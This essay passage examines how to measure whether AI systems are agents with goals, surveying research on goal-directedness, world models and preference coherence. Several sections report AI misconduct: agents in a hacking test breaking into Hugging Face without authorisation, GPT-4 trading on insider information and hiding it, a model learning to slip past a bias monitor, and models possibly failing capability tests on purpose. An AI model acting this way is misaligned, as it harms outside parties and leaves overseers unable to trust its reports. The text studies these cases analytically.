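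The test also considers only what a system actually does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that it could therefore mistake an accident for agency. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, and "it is stopping the water" briefly describes what it does. The paper also points out that the method can reveal little about a system that makes only one choice between two options, because no description of the behaviour can be much shorter than the behaviour itself.

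### What if the actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a rock in a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

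Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses a direction *D*, left or right, and ends up at position *X*. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility *U*, which measures how good the outcome is for the mouse, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left.

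The experimenters then change how the maze works. If they set *q* to 0.1, the two chances swap and a mouse that wants cheese should go left. It should also go left if they keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the floor so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. The mouse must be able to learn about the change, for instance by running the maze many times. If its policy changes in response, *D* counts as a decision and the mouse as an agent.

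The procedure can also separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. If a mouse cares only about cheese, and its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it will stop adjusting its choices to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

If a thermostat's heater is rewired so that it cools the room, the thermostat switches it on at 18 °C, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on indefinitely, so the thermostat fails the test. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the wiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy won't adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced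 a different policy.

A language model's weights are also frozen, but an agent built on one might still adapt, because its context can include the results of its earlier actions. Suppose such an agent controls the room with two tools labelled "heat" and "cool", and somebody swaps what they do. At 18 °C the model calls "heat", and the scaffold adds a new reading of 17 °C to the context. Another call to "heat" brings the room down to 16 °C. If the model keeps calling "heat", the system fails as the thermostat did. If it starts calling "cool" whenever the room is too cold, the system has adapted to a change in what its actions do.

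Whether that is a change of policy depends on what we count as the policy. The function from contexts to outputs is the same, because the weights haven't changed. But the rule "when the room is cold, call this tool" did change during the session. If we count that rule as the policy, the system passes, as long as its scaffold keeps the earlier readings in the context. A control would help show what the change was for. If the experimenters told the system that the temperature no longer mattered and it still adjusted its choice of tool to the room, it could not have been doing so for the sake of the temperature.

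An engineer could also make the thermostat pass by adding one rule that swaps the "on" and "off" signals if the room keeps getting colder for ten minutes after the heater comes on. So the test doesn't require much sophistication. Kenton and colleagues would probably accept this, since they say they want a weaker notion of agency than one that involves planning and self-awareness. But the improved thermostat can cope with only one kind of change. A language-model agent might also cope with a tool that works only on every second call, or one that expects temperatures in Fahrenheit, and experimenters could measure how many such changes it handles.

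### How much better than chance?

Kenton and colleagues' test classifies a system as either an agent or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that comes in degrees. It starts from a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it is trying to maximise that number than by guessing at random.

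To do this, they need to know what somebody pursuing the goal would do. They don't want to assume perfect skill, so for each level of success a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single choice, such a policy takes option *d* with probability

π_β(*d*) = exp(β*U*(*d*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d*′))

where *U*(*d*) is the expected utility of option *d*, the sum runs over all the options *d*′, and β represents how reliably the policy picks the better ones. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. If π is the system's real policy and *n* is the number of options, its maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

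MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(*D*) − log(1/*n*)]

*D* is the option the system takes, and E_π is the average over the choices it actually makes. The first logarithm scores the prediction that assumes a goal, and the second scores a random guess. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, a unit of information. MacDermott and colleagues add up the scores when there are several decisions in a row.

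Suppose a system has two options and takes the one that leads to its goal 90 per cent of the time. Let the utility be +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. The best prediction gives that option a 90 per cent probability, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.10. The average log score of this prediction is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, while a random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. The system's behaviour is therefore about 0.37 nats more predictable than chance. MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time and get 0.19.

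| How often it takes the goalward option | Best β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.37 |

These numbers measure evidence. When a system takes the option that leads towards a goal in nine of ten choices, that record is about 40 times more probable if the system has a 90 per cent chance of taking that option each time than if it chooses at random, because exp(10 × 0.368) is about 40. Longer tasks with more options can therefore produce higher scores.

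In the last row of the table, a system that avoids the goal 90 per cent of the time scores as high as one that pursues it, because the goal is just as useful for predicting what it will do. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving avoidance a negative score, but they don't use it, for simplicity.

The thermostat shows how much this measure differs from Kenton and colleagues' test. If its goal is to move the room towards the set temperature, a working thermostat gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats per decision. If the heater's wiring is reversed, the thermostat always makes the wrong choice but still scores 0.69. A high MEG therefore means that a goal predicts behaviour well under present conditions, but it doesn't show whether the system would act differently if those conditions changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that measuring behaviour after such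 changes might help separate real goals from accidental ones.

When nobody knows the goal, MacDermott and colleagues search over a class of utility functions and report the highest score. The class has to exclude some trivial goals, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly predictable if its goal is to do exactly what it does. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. One would have to choose something further removed from the output, such as the temperature of the room.

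### The choice of frame

In both tests that use causal models, researchers must choose which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on this choice. MacDermott and colleagues found another problem with Kenton and colleagues' test. It no longer finds an agent in the mouse and cheese example if no variables are labelled as mechanisms (the settings, such as *p* and *q*, that govern how the world responds), although the causal relations are the same.

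In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this to every measurement of agency. They adapt a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its actions in light of them. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call a set of these choices a reference frame.

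The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The source of an action depends on which variables the causal model includes. Goals are hard to identify from behaviour because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C may have the goal of doing just that, and a rock may have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts. The language-model agent with the swapped tools is an example of this difficulty.

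Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument. They do not define frames mathematically or prove their main claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train passenger can be at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, but her speed is a fact once we specify the reference point. Similarly, if we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, it fails to adapt to the reversed heater for every observer. Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose. Someone who wants to know what a product will do after its sale has a good reason to leave its designers outside the boundary.

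The comparison with motion is imperfect because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has a similar rule for agency. Still, Abel and colleagues' argument refutes only the claim that a test can show a system to be an agent without further qualification. It can still be true that the model and scaffold together adapt to swapped tools over one session, while the model on a single call does not.

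### Which goal is it?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve goals that make no difference to behaviour. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that is looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one that wanders at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns, all choices are equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard think such cases make the definition too permissive, since every behaviour is then equally well directed at the goal. But they also note that MEG is zero in the maze with no cheese, which seems right. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence, and a maze without cheese provides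 no evidence either way. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that the mouse has no interest in cheese. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that inability can also hide a goal, because a system may keep failing at something it is trying to do.

Rajcic and Søgaard's more serious objection is that, for any goal, one can add another condition and get a narrower goal that fits the same behaviour. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might also want the cheese only if it can eat it today.

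In one experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, the goal that best predicted a system's behaviour differed from the goal it was rewarded for. They placed a simulated system in a grid of 40 squares, rewarded it for reaching a goal region one to four squares long, and measured the goal-directedness of the best possible policy. As the region grew from one square to four, the score for the rewarded goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies could succeed and success was weaker evidence of trying. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always led the system to the nearest squares of the region, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its path better than the goal of reaching any part of the region.

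Experimenters can rule out some of these alternatives. To find out whether the mouse wants one particular piece of cheese, they can swap that piece for another. The coding agent that was asked to stop an online shop charging tax twice may be aiming at a correct shop or only at passing the tests. It can't achieve both goals if somebody gives it a faulty test that passes only when the shop charges the wrong tax. No finite series of experiments will exclude every alternative, but the same is true of people, and we often know well enough what somebody wants. So the objection shows that we can't read a single, exact goal from behaviour. Some goals still fit the behaviour better than others, since a mouse that runs towards cheese wherever we put it is not trying to reach the left-hand wall.

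Their last objection concerns systems that influence one another. Two mice want the same cheese, and the first sees the second move away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the first mouse has to reason about the second, which is reasoning about the first. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This practical limit doesn't imply that there are no goals to find, but it matters for AI agents that routinely deal with people and other AI agents.

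### Situations nobody has observed

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even if we knew that a system was an agent and what it wanted, we still might not be able to predict what it would do in a new situation, because we would not know what it believed.

They generously assume that the system always chooses what it expects to be best, and that its choices follow from a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where observers have watched it.

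In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. *Z* is the patient's blood pressure, 1 for the better level and 0 for the worse, and *Y* is the result, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The AI tries to maximise the average of *Y*. In the observed population, 40 per cent of patients have *Z* = 1. Treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of all patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that improves blood pressure, which makes *Z* 1 for all of them.

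Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit all the data. The first predicts that treatment 1 will work for 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, so an AI with this model will choose treatment 1. The second predicts that treatment 1 will work for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent, so an AI with this model will choose treatment 0. Both models are possible because 60 per cent of the original patients had *Z* = 0, and the data can't show how those patients would have responded with *Z* = 1.

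Sometimes we can rule out a choice. Write P₁ for probabilities when the AI gives treatment 1 and P₀ for probabilities when it gives treatment 0. In this simple case, Bellot and colleagues' theorem says that we can be sure the AI will not choose treatment 0 if, and only if,

P₁(*Y* = 1, *Z* = 1) > P₀(*Y* = 1, *Z* = 1) + P₀(*Z* = 0)

The left side is the success rate of treatment 1 if it fails for everybody whose response at *Z* = 1 we have not seen. The right side is the success rate of treatment 0 if it works for all of them. In the example the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so treatment 0 remains possible. The corresponding test for treatment 1 fails too. If 90 per cent of the original patients had had *Z* = 1, and the success terms had been 0.8 and 0.2, the two sides would have been 0.8 and 0.3, and we could have ruled out treatment 0. We can learn more from the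 old behaviour when the new condition was more common in the observed population.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the medical AI has a goal and acts on its beliefs, so their result does not cast doubt on whether it is an agent. It shows that good behaviour in familiar conditions does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. They also prove that observers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions to be fair or harmful. Observers can still narrow down what the system might do, and they can learn more by testing it under the new conditions, as Kenton and colleagues' method requires. However, a language-model agent that copes with swapped heating tools may not cope with every other change.

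Tests become less informative if a system has reason to behave differently when tested. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with goals its developers did not intend could behave well, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, because doing so served those goals. This is one reason they examine a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might find out which outcomes it is directed at without guessing them in advance, and their answer might still hold when conditions change.

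## Do these systems have goals, and are the goals their own?

Whether AI systems have goals depends partly on what we count as a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as mental states that combine with what one knows to steer behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve them. For example, if someone wants to run the Boston marathon without injury and learns that regular stretching prevents injuries, she will start stretching. A habit doesn't adjust to new information this way, and psychologists use this difference to test whether a rat is pursuing a goal. They let the rat learn where the water is in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little retraining, they take this as evidence that it was looking for water and not just repeating a route.

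People use the word "goal" for at least four things in an AI agent. The assigned task is what the instruction asks for. If a user asks a coding agent to stop an online shop from charging tax twice, the task is to make the shop charge tax once. This task exists only in the context, so the next session can replace it. Instrumental goals are things the system works out as means to the task, such as finding the file that calculates tax. Trained dispositions are lasting tendencies that training has left in the weights, such as keeping answers short or getting tests to pass, and the system brings them to every task. A self-set end would be something the system took up for its own sake, without an instruction or a fixed disposition towards it. For example, the coding agent might decide that past customers deserve refunds and keep working to get them refunded in later sessions, although nobody had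 mentioned refunds.

People who say that AI agents obviously have goals may not disagree with people who deny it, because the first group may mean assigned tasks and the second may mean goals the agents set for themselves. A separate question is whether any of these goals belong to the network or to the persona it portrays.

### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues studied how GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, pursues an assigned task. They gave it a square grid as text, with symbols for walls, open spaces, the model's position and the goal, G. They instructed it to reach G in as few steps as possible, choosing at each step to move up, down, left or right. The text showed the whole grid, so the researchers could calculate the best moves from any position and count how often the model made one of them.

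The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes. About 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. The share fell from 100 per cent on open grids to 67 per cent in the densest mazes. The model did about equally well when the researchers reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it was not relying on a habit that suited certain layouts, such as always heading for the lower right-hand corner.

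Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch the key first. In another, there was a key but no door. A third version had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The researchers compared this version with the same grid without the key.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
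|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equal routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Two equal routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The model mostly treated the key as a means of reaching the goal. It fetched the key every time it needed it and left it alone in 83 per cent of the runs without a door, which is what one would expect of an instrumental goal. But it picked up the useless key in the other 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Still, about 97 per cent of all its moves were optimal, and it nearly always reached the goal.

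Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the task in the prompt competed with associations from training, because in games a key usually leads to progress. If so, a trained disposition sometimes overrode the assigned task. But the instructions may also have caused the detours. The prompt for these grids explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. Perhaps the model sometimes applied this advice where there was no door. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by leaving out the advice, or by replacing the key with a symbol that has no associations.

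The same prompt makes the perfect score with locked doors less impressive. The prompt included an instruction to go to the key first and then to the door if a door blocked the path, so the model didn't have to work out that it needed a key. A coding agent that finds the right file to edit in a program nobody has explained to it gives better evidence that it can form instrumental goals, although the setting is much less controlled.

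### Looking for the goal inside the network

Arghal and colleagues also looked for signs of the goal inside the model. As in the Othello experiment, they trained probes on the numbers inside the network, recorded just before the model started to reason about its move and again just before it gave its answer. One probe used these numbers to predict what was on each square. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, and up to 75.7 per cent on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a simpler probe. It recognised between 83 and 99 per cent of the goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess at the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. The network therefore seems to contain an approximate map of the grid.

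Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. Predictions further ahead were much less accurate, but still better than chance. Using the numbers recorded before the reasoning, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The first probe's accuracy in reading the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network's resources from the layout of the grid to the choice of the next move.

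A poor map could explain some of the model's mistakes. If a woman walks the wrong way because she has misremembered where the station is, she is still trying to get there. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out which moves would have been best if the map they had decoded were accurate. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

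This would be more convincing if the decoded map predicted the model's moves better than the real grid did. But averaged over the grid sizes, about 87 per cent of the moves were best on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded one. The method may partly explain the gap, because it reduced the blurred goal to a single square. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but that standard is easier to meet.

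The probes also don't show that the network uses the information they extract. In 456 trials, the researchers replaced the numbers at a single layer with numbers from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else, and the model's choice of move never changed. It did change when they replaced the numbers at every layer at once, but doing this for the whole text of the grid comes close to showing the model another grid.

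Even if the network does use the map, a map that marks the goal square is only a representational state in List and Pettit's terms, and an agent needs motivational states too. A model instructed to stay away from G would also have to represent G's location, and a probe would presumably find it there too. To find out what makes G a target, researchers could run the same grids with opposite instructions and look for a difference inside the network that reverses the moves when they alter it. The decoded plans are closer to evidence of a goal because they concern what the model will do, but a system following a memorised route also has its next moves stored inside it.

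Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks contain goals that can be found this way. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because very different weights can serve the same goal. However, the networks only sorted data points into categories, so it's doubtful that they had any goals to detect. Arghal and colleagues also avoided the difficulty of comparing different networks by examining the activity of a single one.

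A mouse study that Rajcic and Søgaard cite may be more relevant. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracked how far a mouse had got through a task, and this activity was enough to guide the mouse to several different destinations. If an AI agent works like this, it might pursue a goal reliably without a single internal state that represents the goal.

### Trying and being able

A system that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or it may not be making full use of what it can do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call the extent to which a system uses its abilities for a given goal its goal-directedness, and measure it separately from success. Let *R* be the system's average score on a task, *R*₀ the score it would get by choosing at random, and *R*\* the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities.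 Then

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give towers of 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If its actual towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

To estimate *R*\*, Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts and tested the model on each part separately. In their simulation, the model used an imprecise tool to measure blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A single reading of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging nine readings would reduce that error to about a third of a centimetre. The researchers told the models that they could repeat measurements, and the models did so when estimating a height was the whole task. When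 they needed the heights to build something, every model took significantly fewer readings. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 cm and 10.29 cm for two of them, a difference far too small to rely on. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then carried on without taking any.

No model was fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. GPT-4o shows why ability and goal-directedness need separate scores. It was nearly perfect at building a design the researchers specified, but no better than the other models when it also had to come up with the design, so it got a lower score for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests the score reflects a lasting trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat,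 and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score differently.

A system with a low score may still have goals, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how far it pursued the task in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. Similarly, an employee who measures everything only once so that she can leave on time has goals besides her employer's. A trained disposition that conflicted with the assigned task may therefore explain both the useless key and the missing measurements.

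### Are the preferences stable?

If trained dispositions amount to something like values, we would expect them to fit together. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models do have coherent value systems, which go beyond repeating biases in their training data. The evidence comes from eliciting a model's preferences and computing numbers, called utilities, that fit them, which is possible only if the preferences are consistent. If a model preferred a holiday to a car, a car to a pay rise and a pay rise to a holiday, no set of numbers would fit. Abel and Ho explain that the numbers have no meaning apart from the preferences, since doubling them all or adding ten to each would describe the same preferences equally well.

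Critics can accept that a model's answers are consistent and still question whether they express goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares language models with animals. We can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer what it believes from its actions. We are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two will explain the same behaviour. A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe, or start a role-play. If a model says it would rather save a forest than a factory, it may prefer forests, or it may be playing a character that the question suggested.

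Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives another reason for caution. Suppose a user asks a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model answers 7. If experimenters remove all randomness before that last answer, the model is in exactly the same state each time it begins to answer, yet it may name different numbers in different runs. So it can't have settled on 7 in one run and 4 in another before the user asked. Likewise, a model's answer about what it prefers need not reveal a preference that was already guiding its behaviour.

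This doesn't refute *Utility Engineering*, which is about general tendencies. A model that almost always answers 7 has a stable disposition, even if it never secretly chose a number. But a disposition to answer questions a certain way may not affect anything else the model does. Researchers could test this with an agent that says it prefers forests. They could give it a planning task that doesn't mention preferences, in which protecting a forest makes the result slightly worse by the user's standards.

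Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They wanted to know whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. To separate the two, they ran the same model on the same problem at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

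The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was also true when the researchers compared different attempts at the same problem, so it was not only because hard problems take longer. The longer attempts succeeded about as often as the shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

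Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence counts against persistent wrong goals in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the models had no goals. An archer with a shaky hand may scatter her arrows evenly around the bullseye. All her error is then variance, but she is clearly aiming at the bullseye. One of their experiments is consistent with this. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which they take to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

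*The Hot Mess of AI* also acknowledges that its tasks had clear right answers and that training probably hadn't rewarded the models for the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect that consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. So the paper doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*, because a model could have consistent preferences when it answers short questions and still behave erratically during a long task.

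How erratically a system behaves may also depend on its scaffold. Hägele and colleagues note that random errors tend to accumulate unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers reduces the variance, but this is often impossible for an agent that can't undo an action and try again. A coding agent that runs tests after every change can correct errors another way, and may stay on course for longer than it would in a single stretch of reasoning.

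Having goals should not require perfect coherence. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, but nobody concludes that people and organisations lack goals just because they sometimes act incoherently.

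### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents coordinated without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the incident in August and inferred that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

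Explaining the break-in by the agents' goals, as METR does, lets us make predictions that we couldn't make by describing it only as a long series of commands that training had made probable. If the agents were trying to understand the scorer, giving them the scoring rules at the start should make a break-in less likely, and leaving the answers within easy reach should make little difference. If they were after the answers, the effects should be reversed. Engineers could test this in a closed copy of the environment, and the result would help them decide how to prevent another incident.

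We can't tell from the explanation what kind of goal it was. Understanding the scorer was most likely an instrumental goal, a means to a high score. Getting a high score might have been part of the assigned task, or reinforcement learning might have left the agents with a disposition to seek one. If the agents still looked for a scorer in similar tests without any scoring, that would point to a disposition.

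There may also have been no planning involved. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the model is more likely to have acquired a reflex than to have been hiding its reasons, because its training was so narrow. A reflex is a less plausible explanation of the Hugging Face case, because breaking into a company's systems takes many different steps, each depending on what the last one revealed.

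Even if the agents did plan the break-in, that doesn't show they had set themselves a new goal. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of assuming so "emergence misattribution". A system can do something nobody asked for or foresaw by combining patterns from its training with an objective from its prompt. If that happened here, the goal behind the break-in may not have been the agents' own, though the break-in was just as serious for Hugging Face.

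### Borrowed goals

Many people would object that any goals these systems have are borrowed from designers and users. Chai and Railton contrast current AI systems with natural agents, including humans, which form and change their end goals as well as their plans. Shkolnikov compares a deceptive model to a person who reads out a misleading script on someone else's instructions. Such a person may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script.

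The comparison with a script fits some cases better than others. Shkolnikov discusses an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, received an insider tip, traded on it and then concealed this in its report, though nobody had told it to lie. The prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform, and changes in its wording strongly affected how often the model made the trade. GPT-4 took its goal from the prompt, but unlike a person reading a script, it had to work out what to conceal, so at least some of the means were its own.

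One reply to the objection is that our own goals also come from outside. Evolution made us want food and company, and a woman raised to value honesty didn't choose that value from a neutral starting point. If an outside origin stopped a goal from being one's own, nobody would have goals of their own.

This reply works best for trained dispositions. Evolution selects animals for passing on their genes, but as Smith and colleagues point out, we don't expect animals to think about genetic fitness. They look for food and mates. In the same way, a system that training has selected for low error or high reward need not be pursuing either. It may have acquired some other disposition that happened to produce good results in training. If that disposition is a goal its designers never had, the system can hardly have borrowed it from them.

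Designers may even be unable to specify the goal they have in mind. Abel and Ho describe a theorem about rewards that depend only on the latest step. For some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable, no such reward gives every acceptable policy a higher total than every unacceptable one. Suppose designers want a robot to turn the same way in each of two rooms, either left both times or right both times. Left-left and right-right must then both have higher totals than left-right and right-left. But the two acceptable routes together contain the same turns in each room as the two unacceptable ones. Whatever rewards the designers choose, the two pairs therefore have the same combined total, and the acceptable routes can't both have higher totals than the others.

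The reply is much weaker for assigned tasks. A woman who values honesty takes that value into every job, whereas the coding agent's task lasts only as long as the instruction stays in its context. If the user had asked it to add a tax to every sale instead of removing one, it would probably have worked just as hard at that. The task is less like the product of an upbringing than like an order given to an employee, and an employee usually has her own reason for following orders, such as earning a living or believing in the firm's work. The closest thing in the coding agent is a trained disposition to do what users ask. That disposition may be its own in the way that an animal's drives are, but the particular tasks it leads to change with users' instructions.

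The comparison with upbringing also leaves out that people can revise the goals they were given. Someone whose parents raised her to take over the family farm can decide at thirty that she would rather teach. Chai and Railton suggest that fixed responses require less thought but make an agent less able to adapt, which may be why natural agents came to revise their ends. A current AI agent is less able to do this. If its weights are fixed, its dispositions can't change lastingly until the developer trains it again. If its scaffold saves notes, it could write down a new aim and return to it in a later session, but that aim would last only as long as the notes.

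However, some natural agents can't revise their goals either. Chai and Railton's example of a very simple agent is a sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. It can't plan, let alone ask itself whether to settle at all. If we say the larva has goals, we can't deny that an AI agent has them just because it can't change them. But the AI agent lacks the fuller kind of ownership that people have when they have questioned a goal and kept it.

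A defender of the objection might say that AI agents serve the purposes of their designers and users, whereas a hungry animal serves nobody else's purposes, because evolution has none. But parents have purposes for their children too, and a girl whose parents planned for her to become a violinist may come to love the violin for its own sake, which makes it her goal as well as theirs. A developer can retrain a model far more thoroughly than parents can reshape a child, but even if a surgeon could remove the girl's love of music tomorrow, it would still be hers today. Other critics say that what matters is that an animal will die if it doesn't eat, but that argument is about being alive rather than where goals come from.

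To show that an AI agent had set an end for itself, researchers would need to find an aim that persisted when they reworded the instructions and that changed what the agent did in new situations, even when this interfered with the assigned task. They would also need to rule out that training had rewarded the same aim under another description. Unexpected behavior, such as taking a useless key, would not be enough. The refund example would come close if the agent returned to the refunds in session after session, found new ways to arrange them when the old ones failed, and stopped once it learned that the shop had already paid everyone back.

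## Does an agent have to learn from what it does?

A bee trapped indoors may fly into the same windowpane over and over. *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) points out that we ascribe less agency to an animal when its behaviour is obviously automatic or repetitive. An AI agent can also repeat its mistakes. If a coding agent with fixed weights and no notes wastes an hour on a faulty tool on Monday, it may waste another hour on the same tool on Tuesday.

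Some philosophers think that behaviour counts as action only if it depends on learning. This could mean that the agent must have learned the behaviour, or that it must still be able to learn. A model that has finished training might meet the first requirement but not the second.

### How learning could give behaviour a reason

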